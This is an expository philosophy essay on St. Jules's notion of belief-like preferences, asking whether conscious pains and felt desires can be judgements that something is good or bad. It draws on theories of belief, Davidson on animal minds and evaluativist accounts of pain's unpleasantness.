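# Belief-like preferences: whether conscious pains and felt desires can be judgements of value

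## What is a belief-like preference?

A belief-like preference is a judgement or belief that something is good, bad, better, worse, needed or worth having. Someone who thinks that a trip to the gym today is worth the effort has one, and so does someone who thinks that knowledge is good. Michael St. Jules introduced the term in two essays about welfare, or what makes a life go well or badly for the individual living it. He argued that belief-like preferences may be much more common than they seem, and may not be limited to creatures that can talk or reflect, because a conscious pain or craving might already be a judgement of value, or might give rise to one.

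He published the essays on an online forum, the first in February 2024. Three people commented on his drafts, but the essays were not peer-reviewed, and he presents the argument tentatively. Much of the argument relies on positions from long-running philosophical debates about what beliefs are, why pain is unpleasant and what it is to want something, so it is only as strong as those positions.

For St. Jules, belief-like preferences include conscious everyday goals, such as finishing a task, and larger projects, such as getting married or raising children. They also include moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad or that people should be treated fairly. Satisfaction with one's life also counts when it consists in judging that one's life is going well because work and family are going well. Philosophers use the term "global preference" for a preference about one's life as a whole or the state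 of the world as a whole.

Another of his examples comes from health economics. In a standard gamble, a researcher asks people to compare living with some illness for certain with taking a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and kills with probability 1 − *p*. The *p* at which a person finds the two equally good serves as the value of life with the illness, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. If someone thinks that a 10% risk of dying tomorrow, with good health otherwise, would be better than severe chronic pain for the rest of her life, she values life with that pain below 0.9. Her belief-like preference is her thinking that the one prospect is better than the other, and the number is only a measure of that attitude.

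### Four attitudes in a dentist's chair

A woman with a decayed tooth sits in a dentist's chair. The drilling hurts, and she feels an urge to pull her head away. She also thinks treating the tooth is better than leaving it, and she stays where she is. St. Jules classifies the pain, the urge and the thought separately.

The hurting is a hedonic state, a conscious state of feeling good or bad. A hedonic state need not have a bodily cause. If the patient is ashamed of how long she put off the appointment, her shame is a hedonic state too.

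Her urge to pull away is a felt desire, meaning a desire that she experiences, and she has it whether or not she moves. It is aversive because it drives her away from something. Hunger and attraction are appetitive because they draw people towards things, and anger seems able to do either. St. Jules suggests that felt desires may be defined by their hold on attention. For example, the patient tries to listen to the radio, but the drill draws her attention. This is usually called motivational salience, the power of a stimulus to draw attention because the subject wants or fears it.

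Her view that treatment is better than leaving the tooth is the belief-like preference, and her staying put is a choice-based preference, which consists in what an individual chooses or would choose. St. Jules counts only choices under voluntary control, made for reasons the chooser is conscious of, or choices that carry out conscious intentions or plans. A reflex jerk of the head would not count, nor would sitting still because she was strapped down. Without some such limit, the notion would be trivial, because even electrons could be said to prefer being apart, since they repel one another.

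Pain, urge, judgement and choice mostly go together in ordinary life, which is probably why people manage with the single word "want". In the patient they conflict, because she feels pain and an urge to avoid the treatment but judges that she should have it and chooses to. One can also change while another stays the same. An injection would remove her pain without changing her opinion of dentistry. If she were more afraid of drills, she might choose to walk out while still judging that she should stay.

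The four categories overlap if a conscious pain is already a judgement that something is bad, as the basic argument holds. The patient's pain and her urge would then be special kinds of belief-like preference, and she would hold opposed judgements about what is happening to her mouth. St. Jules recognises this but keeps the separate names, because one of these states can occur without the others even if they all turn out to be of one general kind.

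### Why "belief-like" and not "belief"

St. Jules chose the term "belief-like" so that his category would not depend on which philosophical account of belief is right. Some philosophers hold that to believe a tooth is decayed is to have a representation with that content stored in the mind. Others hold that it is to be disposed to act and react as one would if the tooth were decayed, and others that it is enough for attributing the belief to make the best sense of what the person does. St. Jules also allows that some of the states he is interested in might be appearances of value, in which something seems good or bad, and not strictly beliefs. He thought the obvious alternative, "cognitive preference", was too broad. Controlling attention is a cognitive function and felt desires affect attention, so felt desires would count as cognitive from the start.

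Another reason for caution about the word "belief" is that beliefs and desires have different functions. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, an overview in an online index of philosophical work, describes beliefs as states whose function is to represent accurately how things are outside the mind. When the world doesn't match a desire, by contrast, the person tries to change the world. The patient's view of her treatment looks like a belief by this test, because she is mistaken if the dentist has misread the X-ray and the tooth is sound. But her view is also supposed to be a preference, and we expect preferences to move people to act.

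Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can motivate by itself. Followers of the "Humean" theory of motivation say that it cannot, because motivation always requires a desire. On their view, the patient's judgement keeps her in the chair only with the help of a desire, perhaps to keep her teeth. Their opponents think that some states, especially moral beliefs, both represent how things are and motivate, and they call such states "besires". St. Jules's definition does not depend on which side is right. He points out that people sometimes fail to be moved by what they sincerely believe matters. Someone who thinks flossing is worth the trouble but never flosses still has the belief-like preference.

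St. Jules distinguishes believing a thought from entertaining it. The patient might picture herself leaving, and even consider the idea that leaving would be better, without believing it. People can usually tell which they are doing, but how they can tell is less clear, and St. Jules leaves this open. He mentions one proposal, that judging means entertaining a thought and affirming it, but this still leaves affirming to be explained.

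### Consciousness, representation and concepts

A state is conscious, as the term is used here, if it feels like something to be in it. A toothache is conscious, unlike the regulation of blood pressure. St. Jules requires a belief-like preference to be conscious, or at least capable of becoming so in the right circumstances. The capacity is enough because people are unaware of most of their beliefs at any given moment. A patient who prefers treatment still prefers it when the radio distracts her. But a system that could never be conscious of anything cannot have belief-like preferences.

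Being conscious *of* something bad is different from feeling bad. The dentist can see that the patient is in distress without being distressed himself. St. Jules says the same is true within a single mind, so a creature that merely observed its own negative states would not thereby feel bad. Beliefs are less closely connected to consciousness. A belief has no obvious feel of its own, and he says that people are conscious of their beliefs at least indirectly, by putting them into a form they can experience. The patient says to herself "this will be worth it" and hears the words in her head. People can also express their beliefs by speaking, writing or drawing.

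To represent something is to present it as being a certain way, which can be right or wrong. A map that shows a bridge represents the river as having one, and is wrong if the bridge is gone. A mental state's representational content is the way it presents things. The patient's belief has the content that treatment is better, and perhaps her pain has content too, such as that her jaw is damaged.

A concept is, roughly, what allows someone to think of different things as being of one kind. A person with the concept of decay can recognise it in different teeth, wonder whether she has any, and infer that it will get worse. Many philosophers think that a state can also have nonconceptual content, which is content that its subject lacks the concepts to state, as when someone sees a precise shade of green that she can't classify. This matters for animals, since a dog without any concept of badness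 might still be in a state that presents something as bad. But on many accounts a judgement is built out of concepts, so we would still need to show that being in such a state is a way of judging.

Beliefs and desires can also be occurrent or standing. An occurrent state is playing an active part in someone's thought or behaviour at the time, while a standing state is a disposition to respond in certain ways. The patient has thought for weeks that she should have the tooth treated. This belief was standing while she slept. It became occurrent when she booked the appointment, and again in the chair, when she reminded herself why she had come. Her dread of drills is also a standing state all year, and it becomes occurrent only when the drill starts and the dread occupies her attention. Conscious states are always occurrent, but an occurrent belief can guide behaviour without coming to mind.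 Someone who opens the fridge to get lunch is acting on the belief that there is food in it, but probably isn't thinking about that belief.

Some standing preferences may not be stored as judgements. St. Jules gives life satisfaction as an example. A person forms an assessment of her life when somebody asks, rather than keeping an up-to-date one in mind. Until then, it is true only that she would answer in a certain way. This makes global preferences in humans less impressive than they first seem, as most people spend very little time having them consciously. Pains and felt urges, by contrast, are fully occurrent, so a defender of the basic argument has to say that the judgement occurs in the feeling itself, while it is felt.

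### Cognitive desires

St. Jules cites precedents for the category. Howe wrote of "cognitive desires" and "desiderative beliefs" in 1994, and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has used "cognitive desires" and "ordinary wanting" for something similar.

Berridge distinguishes cognitive wanting from incentive salience. In *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson (2016) put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean incentive salience, a form of motivation that large and robust brain systems generate, with the chemical messenger dopamine playing a central part. A cue such as the smell of food often triggers it, and it comes as a temporary peak of desire. Cognitive wanting, as Berridge describes it in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, has a goal. It typically draws on declarative memories (memories of facts and events that one can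 bring to mind) and on expectations about what an action will lead to, and it depends less on the dopamine systems. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, which applies the distinction to shopping, adds that this goal is declarative, so a person could report it in a sentence beginning "I desire that". The two forms of wanting normally work together, and incentive salience gives a cognitive desire much of its urgency.

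The patient fits this description well. She remembers what happened the last time she ignored a toothache, expects the drilling to prevent a repeat, and wants the treatment for that reason. But Berridge's notion and St. Jules's differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Cognitive wanting in Berridge's sense requires memory and an understanding of what leads to what, and the definition of a belief-like preference mentions neither. Berridge also contrasts cognitive desire with the cue-driven kind, whereas the basic argument would count felt desires as belief-like. A study that found cognitive desires in rats would support the claim that rats have belief-like preferences, but if it found only incentive salience, the question would remain open, because the answer would depend on whether a felt pull towards food can count as a judgement.

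### Preferences as judgements of betterness

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and values, has a notion of preference that is closer to the belief-like kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "*A* prefers *X* to *Y*". They are evaluations because they concern value rather than fact, subjective because they belong to an agent, and comparative because they rank one thing against another, unlike notions such as "good" that apply to one thing at a time.

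St. Jules's definition is wider because it includes plain judgements that something is good or bad. He chose "preference" over "desire" partly because preferences can be purely comparative, but he does not require them to be. The difference hardly matters for the patient, because if she thinks the pain is bad, she can easily make the comparative judgement that its stopping would be better. An animal might be able to make the first judgement but not the second, which requires some idea of the alternative.

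Logicians usually take it as part of the meaning of strict comparative preference that preferring *X* to *Y* excludes preferring *Y* to *X*. So if the patient's judgement gives her a preference for treatment over no treatment, her pain cannot at the same time give her the opposite preference. Either her pain is a preference between other things, such as this minute without the drill over this minute with it, or it is only one of the things she considers in forming a preference.

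Richard Bradley takes the second sort of view in his 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. For him, a preference is an all-things-considered judgement that one prospect is more desirable than another, and a rational agent picks one of the options she ranks highest. He has in mind someone deliberating. The patient in the waiting room is trying to work out whether treatment really is the better option, and she might get it wrong. She isn't introspecting to find out how strongly she wants it. Bradley also treats comparisons as more basic than numerical values, because people can often say which of two prospects is better but not by how much. When explaining someone's behaviour from outside, however, he allows talk of beliefs and desires that never involved a conscious judgement.

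One objection to Bradley is that all-things-considered judgements have to be based on something. The patient weighs the pain, the cost and the future of the tooth, and her attitudes to these are not themselves all-things-considered. Suppose that every consideration she accepts favours treatment, but she muddles her reasoning and concludes that it would be better to go home. Bradley's account implies that she prefers to go home. The objector would say that her reasons still support treatment, and that a preference should be what her reasons support, so she could have one even if she drew the wrong conclusion or none at all. Both sides agree, however, that the overall judgement is based on partial evaluations, and pain seems to fit best in the theory as one of these. It could be a judgement that something is bad in one respect, but it is much harder to see it as a judgement about everything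 the patient cares about.

Economists have also disagreed about whether preferences are judgements. They once derived preference from pleasure, assuming that a person prefers whatever gives her more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure and that economists should use only rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice, without mentioning the mind. By his definition, the patient prefers treatment because she stays, whether she thinks treatment is better or is too embarrassed to get up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal was very influential, but economists have mostly not followed it, and a psychological reading of preference now appears to dominate.

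Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, holds that the preferences economists talk about are judgements that one thing is better than another, everything considered, and that economists are right to use this notion. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) rejects both claims and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of the kind he sought. That may well be true of economics, where a theory can work without describing shoppers' mental states, but it doesn't help with welfare, because the question there is what those mental states are.

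Some philosophers identify desire with a disposition to act, which is different from a choice. On this theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire, for Janet to want a yellow mango is for her to be disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her one. She can have that disposition even while she is asleep or wants something else more. The theory improves on looking only at what people do, because it allows the patient to have a desire to leave that she never acts on. But it still leaves out whether she thinks leaving would be any good.

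Suppose a dog with the same bad tooth is on a vet's table, in pain and trying to pull its head away. It presumably has no idea what the drill is for, so it cannot be comparing treatment with a future of worse toothache, or making an all-things-considered judgement in Bradley's sense. If it judges anything, the judgement must be much simpler, something like "this is bad". According to St. Jules, feeling bad may be enough to make that judgement, without any thought.

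## How could feeling bad amount to believing that something is bad?

St. Jules gets to this conclusion by asking what it takes to believe that something is bad. If it takes no more than an animal in pain is already doing, then the animal has the belief. He states the argument in a few sentences, but it has several steps:

1. To believe that something is bad is to represent it in a negative light, to have a motive to avoid, stop or prevent it, or otherwise to act as if it were bad.
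2. Conscious displeasure and aversive felt desires do these things.
3. So an animal with either of them believes that something is bad.
4. The feeling is conscious, so the belief is conscious too, or at least has a conscious state to represent it.
5. A conscious belief that something is bad is a belief-like preference.
6. So every animal with conscious displeasure or aversive felt desires has belief-like preferences.

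By the same reasoning, pleasure and appetitive desires would amount to beliefs that something is good. St. Jules starts with animals that have conscious feelings and doesn't try to prove here that animals have them.

Most of the difficulty is in step 1. St. Jules drew its three conditions from different philosophical accounts of belief, and he treats each as enough by itself. He acknowledges that a believer might instead have to meet several at once, or that a creature might have beliefs in a more robust sense the more conditions it meets. In a footnote, he also allows that step 2 may hold only when displeasure and an aversive desire occur together, as they often do in pain. The displeasure might supply the negative representation, and the desire might supply the motivation. If so, a low mood with no urge to do anything would be a doubtful case.

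### Four readings of the conclusion

St. Jules says that feelings may be beliefs that something is bad, or may ground, generate or represent such beliefs. Suppose a rat steps on a metal plate left switched on. Its paw jerks back by reflex, and then the paw hurts. The rat licks the paw, limps away, and avoids the plate for days. If the rat believes that something is bad, these claims differ on how that belief is related to the pain.

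The simplest answer is the identity reading, which holds that the pain is the judgement that something is bad, just as water is H2O. On this reading, there is no separate judgement to look for in the rat's mind.

On the constitution reading, the pain amounts to a judgement only because of what else is going on in the rat's mind. Signing a contract amounts to agreeing to it, but a toddler who scribbles on one hasn't agreed to anything. Similarly, a pain might amount to a judgement in a rat, which can learn about the plate and steer round it, but not in a creature that couldn't learn from its pain or act on it.

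On the causal reading, the pain produces the belief, which is a separate state and may last long after the paw has healed.

Finally, the rat might already have the belief, and the pain might express it by making the rat conscious of it (the expression reading). The rat's brain registers the heat as a threat, and the rat experiences this as pain. Similarly, the patient in the dentist's chair became conscious of her belief by hearing the words "this will be worth it" in her head.

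Suppose the rat gets a painkiller an hour after the burn. If the pain was the judgement, the judgement stops when the drug takes effect. If the pain caused the judgement, the rat may go on believing that the plate is bad, just as it may go on remembering where the plate is. If the pain only expressed the belief, the rat still has the belief but has lost the feeling that made it conscious of that belief.

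Only the identity reading leads from feelings to belief-like preferences without further assumptions. On the constitution reading, we would need to know which surrounding conditions turn a pain into a judgement, and whether a given animal meets them. On the causal reading, an animal that could feel pain but couldn't form beliefs would have no belief-like preferences. On the expression reading, we would need an independent reason to think that the belief existed before the pain.

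### Four accounts of belief

St. Jules relied on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of belief, *Belief* (2006), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, including things too obvious to think about, such as the fact that we have heads. They disagree about what this attitude consists in.

Most of them are representationalists, who think that a believer has a mental representation of the supposed fact. In Schwitzgebel's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then thinks about other things. Days later, while watching a video about molluscs with a daughter, Kai remembers the fact and tells her. Storing a representation isn't enough for belief, since Kai could also represent snails as hermaphrodites while doubting that they are. The representation must be ready for the uses typical of belief,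 such as drawing conclusions and working out how to get what one wants.

For the rat to believe that the plate is bad, something in its mind has to represent the plate as bad, and the rat has to be able to use that representation. Evaluativists think that unpleasant pain does represent something as bad, though other philosophers dispute this. Even if the evaluativists are right, the rat can't do much with the representation. Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs were like sentences in an inner language, pointed out that anyone who can think that dogs are insipid and cats are resplendent can normally also think the reverse. This suggests that thoughts have parts the thinker can rearrange. Unpleasantness is a little like such a part, because it occurs in hunger and fear as well as in burns. But the rat can't rearrange it to think that the plate would be bad if someone switched it on, or that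 the plate is *not* bad, since when nothing hurts the rat just has no pain.

Other representationalists think beliefs are more like maps than sentences, and this view might fit a rat better. The rat could have a map of its cage with the plate marked as a place to avoid. But the map would still be there after the pain had gone, so it would be something the pain had helped to produce, not the pain itself.

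Fred Dretske's version of the view leads to a similar result. He held that an organism represents that something is so when it has an internal system whose function is to enter a certain state only if it is so. Certain marine bacteria, for example, contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north is also downwards, so bacteria that follow their magnets swim away from the oxygen near the surface, which is toxic to them. On Dretske's view the magnets represent the direction of safer water, but the bacteria don't have beliefs. To have beliefs, an organism needs many such systems working together, ready to guide behaviour and acquired partly through associative learning, in which it comes to connect one thing with another. The rat meets this condition, because it has learned to connect the plate with pain. But it didn't have to learn to feel pain when something burned it. That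 capacity seems more like the bacterium's magnet. The belief seems to be something the rat acquires because of the pain, which supports the causal reading.

Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, which means he thinks that believing something consists in a pattern of actual and possible reactions. Someone who believes a claim tends to agree when she hears it, rely on it in her plans, accept what follows from it, and show surprise if it turns out false. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine an alien called Rudolfo who emerges from a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Although nobody knows what is inside Rudolfo's head, it seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, because he acts and reacts exactly as someone with that belief would.

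The rat can't agree with anyone, but it has some of the other dispositions that go with belief. It chooses its route to avoid the plate, and it might well stop and sniff if it found the plate cold. Recent dispositionalists also count reactions that nobody else can see. A person in Moscow in 1937 who thinks that Stalin's purges are wrong may never dare to say so. On their view, he has the belief partly because of what he says to himself and the disapproval he privately feels. This may be the best precedent in the literature on belief for St. Jules's proposal, because the belief is about value and consists partly in a tendency to have certain feelings. It fits the constitution reading, with the rat's pain as one part of a larger pattern.

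Dispositionalism doesn't fit the identity reading. As Schwitzgebel notes, a strict dispositionalist may have to say that no passing event is a belief, because an event can only manifest the underlying disposition. The rat's pain is a passing event. A tendency to feel pain isn't enough for belief either, without the rest of the pattern. Before the rat had ever seen the plate, it already had a tendency to feel pain on touching it, but it had no opinion of the plate and walked straight onto it.

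Functionalists define mental states by their functional role, and so they look at what typically causes a state as well as at its typical effects. Pain, for a functionalist, is roughly the state that tissue damage tends to cause, and that tends to cause signs of distress, withdrawal and later avoidance. In creatures that can talk it also tends to cause thoughts such as "that hurts!". For belief, Schwitzgebel lists four typical connections:

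- Thinking about premises tends to cause belief in what follows from them.
- Attending to something's perceptible properties tends to cause the belief that it has them.
- Believing that an action would bring something about, together with wanting that thing, tends to cause an intention to act.
- Believing something tends to lead to saying so, when one is being sincere.

The rat doesn't come to feel pain in its paw by reasoning, and it can report the pain only by squeaking, if at all, so the first and last connections are missing or very weak. Not all functionalists would see this as a problem. Brian Loar, who unlike most functionalists spelled out the connections, emphasised perception and action. Touching a hot plate causes pain about as reliably as looking at a red shirt causes the belief that it is red. But the comparison is ambiguous, because the pain could correspond either to the belief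 about the shirt or to the experience of seeing it. The usual description of pain's role suggests that pain corresponds to the experience, since it lists the thought "that hurts!" among pain's effects, and effects are distinct from their causes.

A defender of St. Jules could make the weaker claim that the rat's pain is an in-between case, with only some of the features of belief. Some philosophers say this about Capgras delusion, in which people insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them but may make little effort to find the missing person. Other philosophers conclude that the delusion is a belief, and others that it isn't.

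Interpretationists say that a creature has whatever beliefs an observer would need to attribute to it to explain its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett compared three ways of predicting what something will do. We can predict a diver's path through the air from the laws of physics, and a jogger's rising pulse from what hearts are for. But if Heddy is boarding up her windows, making phone calls and stocking up on food, we can best explain this by supposing that she thinks a hurricane may be coming. Dennett held that having a belief is just behaving in a pattern that we can capture by attributing beliefs in this way.

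We can predict the rat's detours equally well by supposing that it believes the plate is bad and wants to avoid bad things, or that it believes the plate is hot and doesn't want a burnt paw. Only the first interpretation includes a belief about value. Dennett accepted that two incompatible interpretations can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. Interpretationism also makes the pain irrelevant to whether the rat has the belief, because a rat that behaved the same way but felt nothing would have it too. At most, the pain makes the belief conscious, as on the expression reading.

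So none of the four accounts gives much support to the identity reading, which would make the basic argument easiest. They support the other readings better, but each of those requires assuming more about the rat than that it is in pain. "Belief" may also cover more than one thing. The dissertation *How Beliefs Are Like Colors* distinguishes the beliefs that people attribute to each other in ordinary life, and to a cat who thinks it is dinner time, from the belief states that some cognitive scientists posit. The rat might believe that the plate is bad in the everyday sense, even if a scientist found no internal state that fit the description.

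### Would a thermostat pass?

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating off when the room gets warmer than that, so in a thin sense it acts as if the extra warmth were bad. Dretske's bacteria act as if oxygen were bad. If acting as if something is bad is enough for believing it is bad, as step 1 seems to allow, then thermostats and bacteria have beliefs about value. Most people would take this as a reason to reject step 1.

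Dretske's requirement of associative learning tightens the condition, excluding both the thermostat and the bacteria. Dennett can point out that we already predict a thermostat well from knowing what its makers designed it to do, so talk of beliefs adds nothing. But he admitted that a sophisticated enough chess-playing machine would pass his test, because the easiest way to predict its moves is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen and thinks you won't sacrifice a rook for a pawn.

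St. Jules probably wouldn't worry about the chess machine. He puts the probability that many animals, including many insects, have beliefs at between 80% and almost 100%, and he thinks some existing AI systems probably have them too. He can accept that belief is common because a belief-like preference must also be conscious, or able to become so. A thermostat that can't be conscious therefore has no belief-like preferences, even if we grant that it has beliefs.

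This keeps thermostats out of the conclusion, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A thermostat that felt a faint, neutral tingle whenever it switched off the heating would act as if warmth were bad and have a conscious feeling while doing so, but the tingle wouldn't be a conscious judgement that warmth is bad. If the feeling were unpleasant, we would be much more tempted to say that the thermostat minded the heat, but because of the unpleasantness, not the switching. So the three conditions in step 1 don't seem equally good, and the basic argument seems to depend mostly on displeasure's being a negative representation of something.

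Roderick Chisholm raised another problem with "acting as if" against dispositionalists in 1957. People with the same belief behave differently if they want different things. Someone who believes that it's going to rain will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks the umbrella will help. Likewise, there is no single way to act as if a hot plate were bad. A well-fed rat goes round it, while a starving rat might run across it to reach food, and both might have the same view of the plate. So we can't define "acting as if something were bad" without mentioning what the animal wants.

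### Does pain work like a belief or like a desire?

Philosophers call the difference between the functions of beliefs and desires a difference in "direction of fit". Elizabeth Anscombe explained it with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man comes home with margarine, but "butter" is on both lists. The detective should correct his record, but the shopper has no reason to cross out "butter", because his mistake was to buy the wrong thing. Beliefs are like the detective's record, which ought to match the way things are. Desires are like the shopping list. If you believe there is butter in the fridge and there isn't, you are wrong, but if you only want there to be some, you haven't made that kind of mistake.

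The rat's pain seems to be more like the shopping list. If the pain were a belief that something bad is happening, it would be true while the paw was burning, so nothing would need correcting. But the rat doesn't treat its pain as correct information. It tries to get away, and getting its paw off the plate fixes the problem.

The functional role of belief also suggests that pain is not a belief. On the usual picture, a belief leads to action only in combination with a desire. The rat moves because it believes that stepping off the plate will stop the burning and because it wants the burning to stop. Pain appears to supply that desire. If the pain were instead a belief that the burning is bad, the rat would need a further desire to avoid bad things before it did anything. That further desire seems unnecessary, because a rat in pain already wants to move.

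One reply is that beliefs about value, unlike beliefs about butter, can motivate by themselves, as philosophers who accept besires think moral beliefs do. Pain does have something of both directions of fit. One of its jobs is to track damage, and something has gone wrong if a rat with a nerve injury feels a burning pain on a cold plate. But St. Jules can't rely too heavily on this reply, because he also thinks that people can sincerely believe that something matters and do nothing about it, like the person who never flosses. So on his view motivation isn't necessary for a belief about value, though he can still say that it is sufficient. But then the non-flosser counts as believing that neglecting her teeth is bad because of how she represents it, while the rat counts as believing that the burn is bad because of what it has a motive to do, and it's no longer obvious why we should call both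 of these believing.

Another reply, along the lines of St. Jules's footnote, is to divide the rat's pain into a belief and a desire. We would then need to know what the belief is. If the unpleasantness belongs with the desire, the belief may be only that the paw is hot or damaged, not that the damage is bad.

St. Jules could concede that pain is mostly a desire and still count it as a kind of preference, which is what he was looking for, but he would lose what is distinctive about his argument. He already lists felt desires as a separate category, and few people who think that rats feel pain would deny that rats want it to stop. The basic argument is interesting because it would show that the rat has an opinion, however crude, about what is happening to it. For that, the pain must have a belief's direction of fit as well as a desire's.

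Some philosophers make this requirement part of what belief is. Nishi Shah and David Velleman argue that to think of a state as a belief is to think of it as correct only if its content is true. Others, such as Grace Helton, hold that a believer must be able to revise her beliefs rationally. The rat's pain will fade as the burn heals, but learning something new about the burn won't make it fade sooner. But if the plate stays cold for a week and the rat discovers this, the rat may start walking across it again. By this test too, the rat's lasting attitude to the plate is the best candidate for a belief.

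### Can an animal without language believe anything?

All of this assumes that rats have beliefs. The American philosopher Donald Davidson denied this because he thought belief requires language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* treats his arguments, along with those of Descartes, as historically influential cases against animal thought. If he was right, the basic argument fails at step 3, whatever pain is like.

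In the essay that grew out of the lectures, Davidson retells a story that Norman Malcolm had published about a decade earlier. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this. It rears up against the oak, paws the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought anyone watching would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. We say "thinks" because the dog is mistaken. If the cat had gone up the oak and the dog had done the same things, we could have said that it *knew* where the cat was.

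Davidson's first objection is about what the dog is thinking. We describe its belief using our concept of a tree, but the dog may have no idea that trees have roots or need water. Davidson thought that a belief gets its content from its place in a rich network of other beliefs, and that a dog's network isn't rich enough for it to have any particular belief about the tree. He would presumably have said the same about a rat and a hot plate.

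This argument seems too strong, because people often have beliefs about things they barely understand. As Schwitzgebel mentions, someone who knows no chemistry can believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about it. The dog may well know more about the tree than that, including how it smells and its use for marking territory. Our descriptions of the dog's beliefs are approximate because we have no words for its way of thinking about trees. But if Davidson is right about networks, our descriptions of each other's beliefs may be approximate too. Newen and Starzak (2022) similarly argue, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, that the strongest version of the argument from content over-intellectualises human belief and so sets the wrong standard for animals.

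Davidson's main argument is that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief, and nobody can have that concept without language. He thought a believer has to understand that she could be wrong, and he took surprise to be the sign of this understanding. If you reach into your pocket for a coin and are surprised to find nothing, you realise that you had a belief and that it was false. He also thought creatures get the idea of being wrong only by communicating with each other about a shared world.

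It isn't clear why having something should require having the concept of it. St. Jules points out that a dog can have a stomach without the concept of a stomach. Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), objects instead that Davidson's argument has a false premise on every consistent reading of "the concept of belief". Suppose it means a full understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Most developmental psychologists think children lack this until about age four, but children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it's hard to deny that they have beliefs. Some newer studies suggest that infants understand false belief before they can talk, in which case the concept doesn't require language.

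The concept of belief might instead be only a grasp of the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be, with surprise as evidence of that grasp. Roskies says that infants would then have the concept without language. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two, apparently because they had expected two.

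A follower of Davidson could dispute this evidence. Looking longer shows that what the infants saw didn't match what they expected, but not that they noticed they had been wrong, which is what Davidson meant by surprise. *Animal Belief* (2000), which criticises Davidson's argument but defends his conclusion, makes the requirement more precise. A believer must be able to tell a change in her beliefs from a change in the world, and this supposedly takes language. When the rat finds the plate cold, nothing in its behaviour shows that it can distinguish between the plate having changed and its own expectation having been wrong all along. But we'd still need a reason to think it must be able to do this to have beliefs. If the rat revises its expectations about the plate and acts on the new ones, those expectations do much of what beliefs are for, even if the rat can't reflect on the revision.

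Davidson also tied belief to language because he was an interpretationist, and thought that we have to interpret a creature's beliefs and its speech together. Roskies replies that Davidson would have attributed beliefs to a silent person from what the person did, and that he gave no good reason for treating animals differently. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* adds that we explain what animals do by their mental states, just as we do with people, and that this need not be anthropomorphic. So Davidson doesn't seem to have shown that rats have no beliefs.

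Malcolm's defence of animal belief helps St. Jules less than it seems to. Malcolm argued that people can think something without the thought crossing their minds. Robinson can walk gingerly because he realises that the path is slippery, without having said to himself that it is. Malcolm also observed that a man can feel a pain in his leg without the thought that his leg hurts occurring to him. So the dog can have its belief about the oak without anything corresponding to that belief in its consciousness, whereas St. Jules needs the rat to be able to experience its belief. And if people can be in pain without thinking that they are, then a pain isn't a thought about itself, and a defender of the identity reading has to say what other kind of judgement it could be.

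Davidson's idea that a believer must be able to be wrong is also worth keeping, even without the part about language. Murphy's course notes on him, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate it with the hammer orchid, a flower whose lip looks so much like a female wasp that male wasps try to mate with it. Whether a wasp has made a mistake depends on whether it was trying to mate or to produce offspring, and Murphy thinks there is no such distinction for the wasp, so it has no belief that could be false. The rat with a nerve injury raises a similar question when its paw hurts on a cold plate. If its pain is a judgement that the plate is harming it, that judgement is false, but it's hard to see how the rat could ever be wrong in judging that the pain itself is bad, because the pain is just as unpleasant as that of a real burn. The comparison with belief therefore works better if the rat is judging its paw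 or the plate rather than its own pain.

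## Does an unpleasant pain represent something as bad?

The basic argument relies on displeasure being a negative representation of something, and philosophers known as evaluativists defend this claim about bodily pain. David Bain, in *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness*, attributes the view to Bennett Helm, to Brian Cutter and Michael Tye, and to himself. It makes two claims:

1. Being in pain consists in having an experience that represents part of one's body as being in a certain condition, such as being damaged.
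2. The pain is unpleasant because it also represents that condition as bad for oneself.

Suppose you step into a scalding bath. According to the first claim, your pain represents your foot as damaged, much as your visual experience represents the bath as white. Both experiences can be wrong. The bath might look white only because of the lighting, and people who have lost a foot sometimes feel pain where it used to be. According to the second claim, your pain also represents the damage as bad for you. If it didn't, you would still be in pain, but the pain wouldn't be unpleasant.

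Evaluativists separate the two claims because it seems that a pain can occur without being unpleasant. Morphine, for example, sometimes leaves people with a pain that no longer bothers them. Evaluativists can say that this pain still represents the same damage but no longer represents it as bad. They can also explain why some pains are more unpleasant than others, since badness comes in degrees. One injury can feel worse for you than another, just as one wall can look brighter than another.

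People with sore feet say that their feet feel bad, but Bain doesn't treat this as evidence that unpleasant pain represents something as bad, since they may mean only that the feeling is bad, or that something in their feet is causing a bad feeling.

### How could a pain come to represent badness?

Cutter and Tye use a general theory of perception to explain how pain could represent something without people having agreed on its meaning, as they did for road signs. On their theory, an experience represents blue if, in the circumstances in which human vision evolved, people had that type of experience when and only when something blue was present, and because it was present. The experience tracks blue things, somewhat as a fuel gauge tracks the fuel level.

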